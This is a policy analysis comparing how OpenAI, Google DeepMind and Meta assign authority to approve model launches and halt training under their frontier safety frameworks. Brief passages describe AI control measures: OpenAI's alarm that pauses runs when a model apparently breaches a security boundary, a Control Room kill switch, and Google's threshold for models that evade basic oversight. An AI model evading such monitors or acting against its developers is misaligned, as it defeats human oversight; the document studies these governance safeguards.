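The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to deploy and whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI sets no conditions on who the designated person may be, so the CEO could choose the head of safety or the head of the product about to launch. The framework doesn't require him to announce the choice.

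### If the chief executive disagrees with the SAG

Version 2 can be read two ways on whether the chief executive may launch a model with dangerous biological abilities after the SAG finds its safeguards too weak. Such a model "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. On a strict reading, the SAG's finding settles the question and the launch would break the rule.

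The text better supports the reading that Leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) when the group finds safeguards insufficient. OpenAI writes that Leadership can "approve or reject" the SAG's recommendations, and the right to reject them would mean little if it didn't cover those Leadership disagreed with. Leadership can also accept residual risks. The chief executive could therefore decide that the safeguards are good enough and go ahead. The framework would still require the safeguards to be sufficient, but he would judge whether they were.

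OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but not Leadership's reasons if it overrules the group. It will publish its reasons for major deployments, but doesn't promise to disclose that the SAG advised against them. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so an override would probably become known inside the company. Outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI disclosed it or someone leaked it.

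Leadership can make decisions "without the SAG's participation", and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it can't block a decision by prolonging its review. Without such a clause, a deadlocked or understaffed group could delay a harmless product for months, or the chief executive might have to wait for a meeting before shutting something down in an emergency.

But the chief executive can use the clause outside emergencies, and can use it to launch a model as well as to stop one. Evaluators must still submit their report before a covered deployment, and the SAG is still supposed to review it, but leadership doesn't have to wait for that review before deciding.

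### Who sits on the SAG

Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed by Leadership. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG", so a majority of members could not overrule the chair. The framework has no rule on removing a member early, but a chief executive who disliked a member's advice could wait for the term to end and appoint someone else.

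Because executives choose the members of the advisory group, any independent check has to come from the board. Executives commonly choose their own advisers, and an advisory group doesn't need to be as independent as a court.

OpenAI describes the SAG as an internal, cross-functional group of the company's leaders. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says the group provides "structured oversight and decision making". Version 2 of the framework does not name the members, fix their number or reserve seats for particular jobs, so readers can't tell how many members also run research or product teams that would benefit from a launch.

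The group has more influence earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI derives its thresholds from these models, and the group also judges whether a particular AI model has crossed a threshold. A chief executive who wanted to launch against the group's advice would have to dispute an existing assessment, which is harder than deciding when there is no assessment.

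### What the board and its committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of OpenAI's board. Under Appendix B, OpenAI will give the SSC "visibility into processes", and the SSC can review decisions and require reports and information from Leadership. The power to overturn a decision belongs to the full board, which OpenAI says "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" if necessary.

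The second half of that sentence lets the board do more than reverse decisions. A training run already under way may involve no recent decision to reverse, but it is a course of action, and the board could mandate a different one. This is the clearest basis in version 2 for a body other than Leadership to order a halt. However, the clause doesn't mention training, and the board has to find the intervention "necessary", which OpenAI doesn't define.

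To reverse a decision, the board must also know about it. Version 2 does not require Leadership to notify the committee before a launch or to wait for its view, so customers might already have the model by the time the board objects.

In September 2024, OpenAI had announced a stronger role for the committee. The SSC, along with the full board, would oversee model launches and have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The announcement did not require the committee's approval for every launch, so the committee would have to step in to delay one. Version 2, published seven months later, neither repeats nor withdraws this authority.

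The authority to delay covers releases and is hard to read as covering training. If the committee delayed a release, customers wouldn't get the model, but engineers could keep making it more capable. Staff could probably still use it too, since companies don't ordinarily call internal use a release. The committee's powers over training are those in Appendix B. Its right to review decisions isn't limited to launches, so it can ask Leadership to explain a decision to start or continue a training run. If it dislikes the explanation, it can take the matter to the full board.

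It is also slightly unclear which board this is. Version 2 refers to the "OpenAI Board of Directors", while OpenAI's 2026 companion document places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation's board presumably also holds the power to reverse decisions. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee systemic risk.

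### The High and Critical levels

Version 2 of the framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines both thresholds for three "tracked" categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
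| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

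A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it can act as a research agent better than human scientists, or if it brings about a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and the pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If OpenAI relied on it alone, research would have run at five times its 2024 speed for months before the rule on Critical models applied.

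At the High level, most duties apply to deployment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model, and must protect the weights from theft while developing it. Training can otherwise continue, and the framework has no separate approval step for it. Cybersecurity is the only area with a specific duty for internal use. There, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before deploying the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, the only safeguard the framework lists at High is security, although a model that speeds up AI research is most useful, and arguably most dangerous, inside the company that built it.

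*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the attention to misalignment during internal deployment a clear improvement on the earlier text. It also argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the parts on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A loose standard such as "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it, who at OpenAI is ultimately the chief executive.

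### What "halt further development" requires

At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For biological and chemical risks and for self-improvement, Version 2's threshold table adds an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The cybersecurity entry is almost identical, but refers to "security controls standards".

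Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) interprets this as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches the threshold, to give the company time to work out further protections. That is a fair reading, since the instruction states no exceptions. However, it appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the framework's main text requires safeguards during development without mentioning a halt. OpenAI could argue that a guideline leaves it some discretion.

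To end the halt, OpenAI only has to have specified the safeguards, which it could do by writing them down without building them. The general rule on Critical models also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. Together, the two provisions seem to mean that OpenAI stops until it knows what protections it needs, and resumes only with those protections in place. But the SAG's procedure for judging whether safeguards are sufficient refers to a "proposed deployment", and Version 2 has no equivalent procedure for judging whether they are good enough to continue a training run.

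It is also unclear whether the requirement to halt "further development" covers only the model that crossed the threshold or also a more powerful successor already in training. The narrower reading is more natural, but it would allow OpenAI to halt one Critical model and start training another that it expected to become Critical. A different section partly covers that case by requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't require the company to halt them.

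The power to halt training is implied, and it probably belongs to the chief executive, since Leadership makes all final decisions and engineers would normally take such an order from management. The SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it could also stop a run if a halt follows automatically from that finding. But Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations and decide without it, so a chief executive who disputed the finding could presumably refuse to act on it. The board could then mandate a halt, if it knew about the dispute.

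The chief executive, who has to order the halt, can probably also approve the standard that ends it. Specifying a Critical standard would most likely mean changing the framework, and changes go through the usual process, in which the SAG recommends and Leadership decides.

Before any of this can happen, someone has to notice that a model in training has become dangerous. OpenAI writes that it evaluates models during development as well as before deployment, but its detailed procedure focuses on deployments. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model not near release could pose a severe risk during development, it will "select an appropriate checkpoint" to cover under the framework. The framework doesn't specify who makes that choice or how often models must be tested. The SAG can request a deep dive when automated tests suggest that a model may be nearing the Critical threshold, but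 this depends on someone having run the tests.

### What changed from the 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, has the same basic chain of command as version 2. The SAG advised, the chief executive or a designated person decided, and the board could reverse the decision, a power that version 2 states in the same words. The beta also included the filibuster clause. The two versions differ in what the board is told, when OpenAI tests its models and how OpenAI states the limit on development.

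| Matter | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the SAG and its chair | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, and a copy of each case the SAG sends to Leadership | Its committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Requesting urgent review | The Preparedness team | "We" |
| Testing during training | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a checkpoint OpenAI selects, if it forecasts a severe risk during development |
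| Condition for release | Risk no higher than "medium" after mitigations | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a High or Critical model |
| Condition for further development | Risk no higher than "high" after mitigations | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

The change in what the board receives probably matters most. Under the beta, directors were to get documentation "without needing to proactively ask", including a monthly report on risk levels and forecasts. Under version 2, the committee has to know what to ask for. OpenAI may well brief it regularly, but the written guarantee is gone, and a board that can only reverse decisions depends heavily on hearing about them early.

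The beta's limit on development was also easier to apply. It was one of the safety baselines in the governance section, and it referred to a score that the Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, had to keep up to date. Version 2 leaves open whether engineers may keep training a halted model to fix it, but the beta allowed this by exempting work that made a model safer.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. The Preparedness team discovers a much better prompting technique and now forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The team asks for urgent review. The SAG accepts the evidence "and the CEO agrees", which triggers the limit, so OpenAI will not continue training that model until mitigations would keep the risk at High or below. The SAG proposes the mitigations, the CEO approves them and the board does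 not overrule him. Before the model reaches Critical, an outside auditor checks that the mitigations work, if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

The example gives the sequence more explicitly than anything in version 2. It also shows that the beta's firm-sounding limit depended on the chief executive, because training stops after he agrees with the SAG's assessment. OpenAI didn't describe what would happen if he disagreed, except that the board could overrule him.

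In both versions, the urgent route speeds up the SAG's review and requires the chair to coordinate with Leadership on any "immediate reaction", but its weakness is that it does not suspend the run in the meantime. The beta also called for safety drills at least once a year to practise responding to a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI gave these drills a lower priority in version 2, saying it preferred to test its safeguards continuously.

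Version 2 is stricter than the beta in some respects. The beta defined deployment as releasing technology "for external impact", which left out internal use, whereas version 2 covers significant internal agents. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is also lower, so the halt instruction applies sooner. The beta required a model that could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems". However, two risks that could have stopped development at the Critical level under the beta no longer do so. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself in the wild to a list of research topics.

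The beta also described pausing deployment or development as "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". Version 2 is firmer in that it omits that phrase and tells OpenAI outright to halt at Critical.

### What OpenAI has added in 2026

OpenAI's publications since May 2026 discuss training much more than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does. They describe reviews, alarms and off switches, but are much less specific about who approves a training run.

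OpenAI's May companion document contains the only explicit reference to approving development. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". OpenAI does not say who gives this approval. It will record why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and, where available, outside experts. If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further mitigations, but the document does not state that development would stop.

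The August post gives more detail about emergencies. OpenAI runs a monitoring system during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says that if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, "those teams are expected to pause the activity".

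This is the closest OpenAI has come to naming people who can halt training on their own initiative. It also reverses the usual default, in which a run continues until somebody decides to stop it. If one team thinks the alarm is false and another isn't sure, they haven't conclusively settled the matter, so the activity should stop. However, the rule responds only to a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to get into a system it shouldn't reach. A model that was becoming able to design a biological weapon might never set off the alarm. OpenAI doesn't say in the post who may restart the activity, and since the rule describes its "current implementation", the company could presumably change it without amending the framework.

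In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned.

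If OpenAI adopts this as a binding rule, a run would need a fresh justification to continue, which would be a bigger change than anything in version 2. For now, OpenAI says only that this "should" happen. The requirement applies to reinforcement learning, so it would not cover pre-training. It also doesn't name anyone who must read the documentation and approve or reject it. In the imagined government project described earlier, the technical team had to take its safety case to the board before training could resume. OpenAI's engineers could produce an excellent safety case and still not know whose approval they needed. The company said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, which may specify who decides.

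OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the SSC oversees them. The passage doesn't specify who makes these determinations or who can stop a run. "May" is also weaker than Appendix B, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. Perhaps OpenAI means that routine decisions during research don't need to go to the SAG, which would be reasonable given how many there must be. Unless the promised rewrite changes the rule, the final decision on a contested determination would still belong to the chief executive or the person he designates.

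OpenAI can now carry out a halt much faster once somebody orders one. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a system called the Control Room can stop research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to install their own off switch. IT之家 does not report who may give the instruction.

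## Who decides under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, gives the power to approve a dangerous model's launch to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. Its approval rule is firmer than OpenAI's because the launch can't go ahead until that function agrees. The framework has no approval step for training, and since September 2025 it has not mentioned pausing a model's development.

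Version 3.1 still appears to be in force in November 2026. It was the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July, and Google does not seem to have published another since.

The framework's section on governance structure is three sentences long. Google describes its internal structure for carrying out the framework as well established and comprehensive, and says it has clearly divided the work of judging and reducing risks among all levels of the company. It adds that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this section "thin" and criticises Google for not specifying who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a deployment. The rules on approval are in other parts of the framework and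 depend on which threshold a model has reached.

### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google works out the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then sets the level at the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant but not severe". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, says the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

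| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Deployments that need approval | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (Critical) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External | Level 2+ |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (Tracked) | Gives the same people help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | External | None stated |
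| Cyber (Critical) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (Critical, exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale | External | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (Tracked) | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | External and high-risk internal | None stated |
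| AI research acceleration (Critical) | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | External and high-risk internal | Level 3 |
| AI research automation (Critical) | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | External and high-risk internal | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, and the plus sign marks extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The GovAI commentary welcomes the Tracked levels but points out that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, although this is almost the only difference between the two weapons thresholds. The distinction affects how much evidence the approver sees, since Google requires a safety case only at a Critical level.

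### Approval before a launch

When a model reaches any of these levels, staff build safeguards, test them and write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains. External deployments then "take place only after" the governance function determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. This requires approval before launch, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can decide without waiting for the advisory group. Google implies this power without identifying the body that holds it.

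When assessing misuse risks, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rivals already offer. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. At Anthropic, this kind of argument needs the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it plays a major role in the decision. At Google, the same unnamed function considers it like any other factor.

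Google normally tests a new frontier model against the thresholds before its first external deployment. The function can waive this testing for a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a small group of trusted testers, if it finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold.

The rule is looser for later versions of a model, which need a new assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The framework doesn't say who makes this judgement. A product team could presumably decide that an update was minor, and the governance function might never see it.

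After a launch, staff must send material changes to a safety case back to the function for review. Google mentions revising the safety case or risk assessment as possible results, but not withdrawing the model. The framework doesn't explicitly give the function the power to reverse its own approval, though someone at Google can surely withdraw a model.

### Use inside Google

A model that reaches only a misuse threshold needs no approval for internal use. Google could therefore let all its employees use a model that gives dangerous help with biological weapons without the governance function's approval. Google reasons that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls already address the risk of insider misuse.

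For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, the function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments". Google defines these as releases to its employees for uses that could enable severe threats. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) had applied the rule to "large scale" internal deployments instead. Ten engineers using a model to rebuild Google's security systems now need approval, which they probably didn't under version 3.0. Thousands of staff using the same model to summarise documents may no longer need it, though they probably did before. The new test is probably better, because the danger depends more on what a model can reach than on how many people use it. But Google doesn't specify who decides which uses are high-risk.

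The approval may also come too late. Google requires it only once a model has reached a threshold, and the only assessment with a clear deadline is due before the first external deployment. By then, staff may have been using the model for research for months. Google partly addresses this with alert thresholds, set slightly below the Critical levels so that one round of testing can show that a model may reach a Critical level before the next. It may also use data on the pace of its own research.

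A model reaches the acceleration threshold only after it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. Much of the internal use that the function ought to approve would therefore take place before the rule applied, and earlier testing can't fully solve this problem.

### Training after a model reaches a Critical level

Google can continue training a model that has reached a Critical level without first having adequate deployment safeguards. For misuse thresholds, version 3.1 requires those safeguards only for external deployment. For the research thresholds, it requires them for external and high-risk internal deployment, but "not further development".

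The remaining condition for training is that Google must protect the model's weights to the recommended level or otherwise judge their protection adequate, such as because it matches what other developers do for similar models. If it meets that condition, Google could further train a model that fully automates the work of a research team, and the governance function wouldn't have to approve the run. The framework identifies who judges the security only as "we".

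Google doesn't specify what happens if security is inadequate. The model would presumably no longer count as posing an acceptable risk for further development, so a halt would naturally follow. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions with "for example", and version 3.1 dropped those words, which makes the list look more like a complete set of requirements. This is the best evidence in the current text for a power to halt training, but it is only an inference, and the framework doesn't specify who would order or end the halt.

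If a model has reached a Critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google's stated aim is to share relevant information with government authorities where this would help safety. The framework doesn't mention stopping training, even in this case.

There is a reasonable case for regulating training more lightly than launches. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, so protecting the weights during training removes most of the misuse risk. The case is weaker for a model that might act against its developers, because it could do so during training if it had access to tools. This is presumably why OpenAI's alarm system covers reinforcement learning as well as evaluations.

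### When the councils appeared and disappeared

Earlier versions had more to say about halting, and one of them named some of the people who might order it.

| Version | Who approves | What they approve | Putting development on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Google "would" do so, or add other protocols, if mitigations weren't ready |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Bodies "such as" three named councils | Response plans | A response plan "may" include it |
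| 2.0, February 2025 | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | Safety cases before general public release | Not part of this review |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "The appropriate governance function" | Safety cases before external and some large-scale internal deployments | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "The appropriate governance function" | Remaining risk before external and some high-risk internal deployments | Not mentioned |

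Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was the first version to name any councils. When a model reached an alert threshold, Google would draw up a response plan for approval by bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. This wording might have allowed approval by just one council, or by another body altogether. A response plan could put further development on hold, so approving these plans is the closest any named body has come to having authority over training under this framework.

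No version of the framework gave the councils the power to approve launches. Under version 2.0, safety cases already went to an unnamed body. Version 3.0 removed the councils' names, the requirement for anyone to approve a response plan, and the reference to a hold. Flynn and colleagues announced that version without explaining any of these changes.

Version 3.0 also required launch approval in many more cases. Under version 2.0, a safety case needed approval only before general availability, meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a large private release to selected customers could go ahead without it. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external deployments of models at a Critical level, and to large-scale internal deployments for the research thresholds. The same version removed the named councils from the text and did not say who gives the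 approval.

### Do the councils decide or advise?

The two Google DeepMind councils mostly advise, according to the company's descriptions. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal review group co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises their teams. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in December that the council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments.

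Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the council as analysing risks and "making recommendations on safety measures". Legg is one of the four authors, so this description is partly his own.

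These descriptions are hard to reconcile with version 2.0 of the framework, which Google had published two months before that post. Version 2.0 named both councils as examples of bodies that would approve response plans. Under that version, the AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how the company was implementing the framework. Perhaps the councils advise on most matters and approve a few. The framework no longer names either council, so no current text gives them the power to decide on a launch or a training run.

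### The forum that approves releases

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a separate document from the framework, published in February, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Products built on the models go through other forums and risk reviews.

The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate for the "appropriate governance function", at least for public releases. But Google doesn't say so, and the *Progress Report* doesn't give the forum's members, its voting rules or the executive it answers to. It is also unclear whether the forum approves internal use. The framework's glossary describes internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees", so approving them would be part of the forum's job if both documents use "releases" in the same way. Neither document gives the forum any role in deciding whether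 to continue training.

In the report's case study of Gemini 3, a model Google released in 2025, the company doesn't identify who judged the model safe to deploy. Google says it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and got assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. It also refers to a published explanation of why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

### Chief executives, the board and disagreements

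Version 3.1 assigns no decision to any individual, including the head of Google DeepMind and Google's chief executive, and it doesn't mention Alphabet's board. Version 2.0 names Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, only in the acknowledgements, as one of the leaders who oversaw its writing.

Outside the framework, some of Alphabet's directors sit with Google's senior managers on the AGI Futures Council, which Google says gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. The council could give directors an early view of safety problems, but it doesn't require anyone to consult them before a launch. Alphabet's board can presumably overrule management under its ordinary corporate authority, while OpenAI's framework explicitly gives its board the power to reverse decisions.

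The framework also has no rule for settling disagreements. Under version 2.0, if the AGI Safety Council had wanted to hold a model and the Responsibility and Safety Council had not, the "and/or" wording would have let Google treat either council's approval as enough. Version 3.1 refers to escalation procedures, so a dispute would probably go to more senior people. The final decision might fall to the head of Google DeepMind or to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, but the text doesn't indicate which. It is also unclear whether a launch would wait during the escalation, although the requirement for prior approval suggests that it should.

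### Why name a function instead of a person?

Google hasn't published a defence of this wording, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Google launches many kinds of model in many ways, and a pilot with a few testers may not need the same reviewers as a worldwide release. A function can also combine expertise in biology, security and law that a single officer is unlikely to have, and it keeps its authority when somebody leaves.

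A leadership change in August 2026 strengthened the last argument. According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become Alphabet's chief scientist. He stayed on as DeepMind's chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over the unit. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring followed model delays and a series of prominent departures. Version 3.1 needed no amendment, though a framework that named Hassabis as the approver would have needed an urgent one.

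But the same flexibility lets Google change who decides without telling anyone. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The plan raised concerns inside Google that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The move could matter a great deal if that team helps with launch approval, but outside readers can't tell whether it does because Google hasn't disclosed who handles launch approval.

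Outsiders also can't check whether the approvers are independent of the people who want to launch, or whether they ever refuse. An employee who believes a launch skipped its review may know which body to ask about, but a regulator or journalist relying on the framework would first have to ask Google which function was "appropriate", and Google could choose its answer after the launch.

Google could keep most of the flexibility without this secrecy by naming an office or a committee. Anthropic's policy gives powers to the Responsible Scaling Officer without naming the employee, so the rule still applies when staff change, and outsiders know which post is accountable. Version 2.0 of Google's framework took a similar approach by naming the three councils. Google could likewise name the Launch Review forum, publish the jobs its members hold, and specify who decides when they disagree.

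## Who decides under Meta's framework?

Meta is more specific than Google about who decides. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, gives the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk the job of judging how dangerous a model is and whether to deploy it. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, but two passages conflict on whether the director can approve a launch alone. The framework doesn't explicitly give either officer the power to halt training, and Meta has replaced its earlier promise to "stop development" of the most dangerous models with a condition for continuing development.

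Meta called the document the Frontier AI Framework through version 2, and may since have renamed or replaced it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an October announcement of two new models, refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" but does not specify whether this is a new document or a new name for version 2. If it is a new document, the rules on who decides may have changed.

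### How Meta sets a risk threshold

Meta considers catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios and tests how much a model would contribute to them. In one such scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill succeeds at complex laboratory work.

A model's risk is "moderate or lower" if it couldn't substantially contribute to any scenario, and High if deploying it could. The risk is Critical if continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it would "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. A model contributes substantially if it is a material factor in the outcome, and uniquely enables a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor.

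Staff typically test a version of the model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign the threshold, which determines what protections the model needs before Meta can consider deploying it. The word "and" suggests that both must agree, so the director could hold out for a higher threshold. But Meta has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them, and one of them reports to the other.

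In cybersecurity, a test score can delay a launch without either officer's involvement. If a model solves at least 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it in the proposed setting until staff have finished harder tests. Training can continue in the meantime, because a High rating restricts only deployment.

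### Two passages on approving a launch

Once safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment, with specialists from other fields if needed. Meta describes the decision that follows in two ways.

| Passage | Wording | Whose approval seems to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2.1.3, on the decision | "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk will determine" whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment | Either officer's |
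| Section 2.3, on accountability | Deployment follows consultation with relevant teams and happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer" | Only the Chief AI Officer's |

If "or" in section 2.1.3 has its ordinary meaning, either officer alone can approve a launch, and section 2.3 only describes the usual practice. The director could then approve a launch while the Chief AI Officer was away. The Chief AI Officer could approve a model without the extra tests the director had asked for.

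On a stricter reading, every launch needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Section 2.1.3 refers readers to section 2.3 for more information, so section 2.3 presumably contains the fuller rule. Its mention of the Chief AI Officer's approval would also serve little purpose if the director's approval were enough. The director could still ask for tests or require safeguards, but could only recommend approval.

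The passages would also be compatible if the Chief AI Officer approved major releases personally and delegated smaller ones to the director. Some delegation would be sensible, because Meta's definition of deployment covers everything from use by its staff to publishing a model's weights, but the framework doesn't mention any.

The stricter reading fits the text best, but the readings differ only on the director's power to approve. Under every reading, the Chief AI Officer can approve a launch that the director opposes. The director's best chance to prevent a launch probably comes earlier, when the two of them assign the threshold, because a model rated High needs safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

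Meta's mandatory, company-wide risk review for new launches may be another check. The review has to show that risks are sufficiently mitigated and verify that the mitigations are in place. Someone involved in it might be able to hold up a model, but Meta doesn't say who runs the review or what happens if a launch fails it.

The approval rules also appear to cover internal use, since Meta's definition of deployment includes making a model available only to its own personnel. However, some requirements apply only to certain types of deployment. For a model rated High for chemical and biological risks, for example, Meta requires strong evidence of effective safeguards only before external deployment. Meta's staff might therefore be able to use such a model without those safeguards, although an officer would apparently still have to approve its internal deployment.

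### The director, the chief executive and the board

Meta makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for overseeing the whole evaluation and mitigation process. That officer must also give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work on risk. The director carries out the risk assessments, produces the published reports on them and updates the framework. The director is also responsible for "related deployments", so the director helps to launch the models as well as assess them.

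Meta doesn't say who appoints the director or can remove them. It also gives the director no formal way to take a disagreement to the chief executive or the board. Even employees' reports of breaches go to these two officers and an internal governance team.

The governance section assigns no decision to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive decides, alone or with others. Zuckerberg can presumably use his ordinary managerial authority to overrule the Chief AI Officer, either to stop a launch or to let one proceed. But the framework doesn't require anyone to consult him or to record that he intervened.

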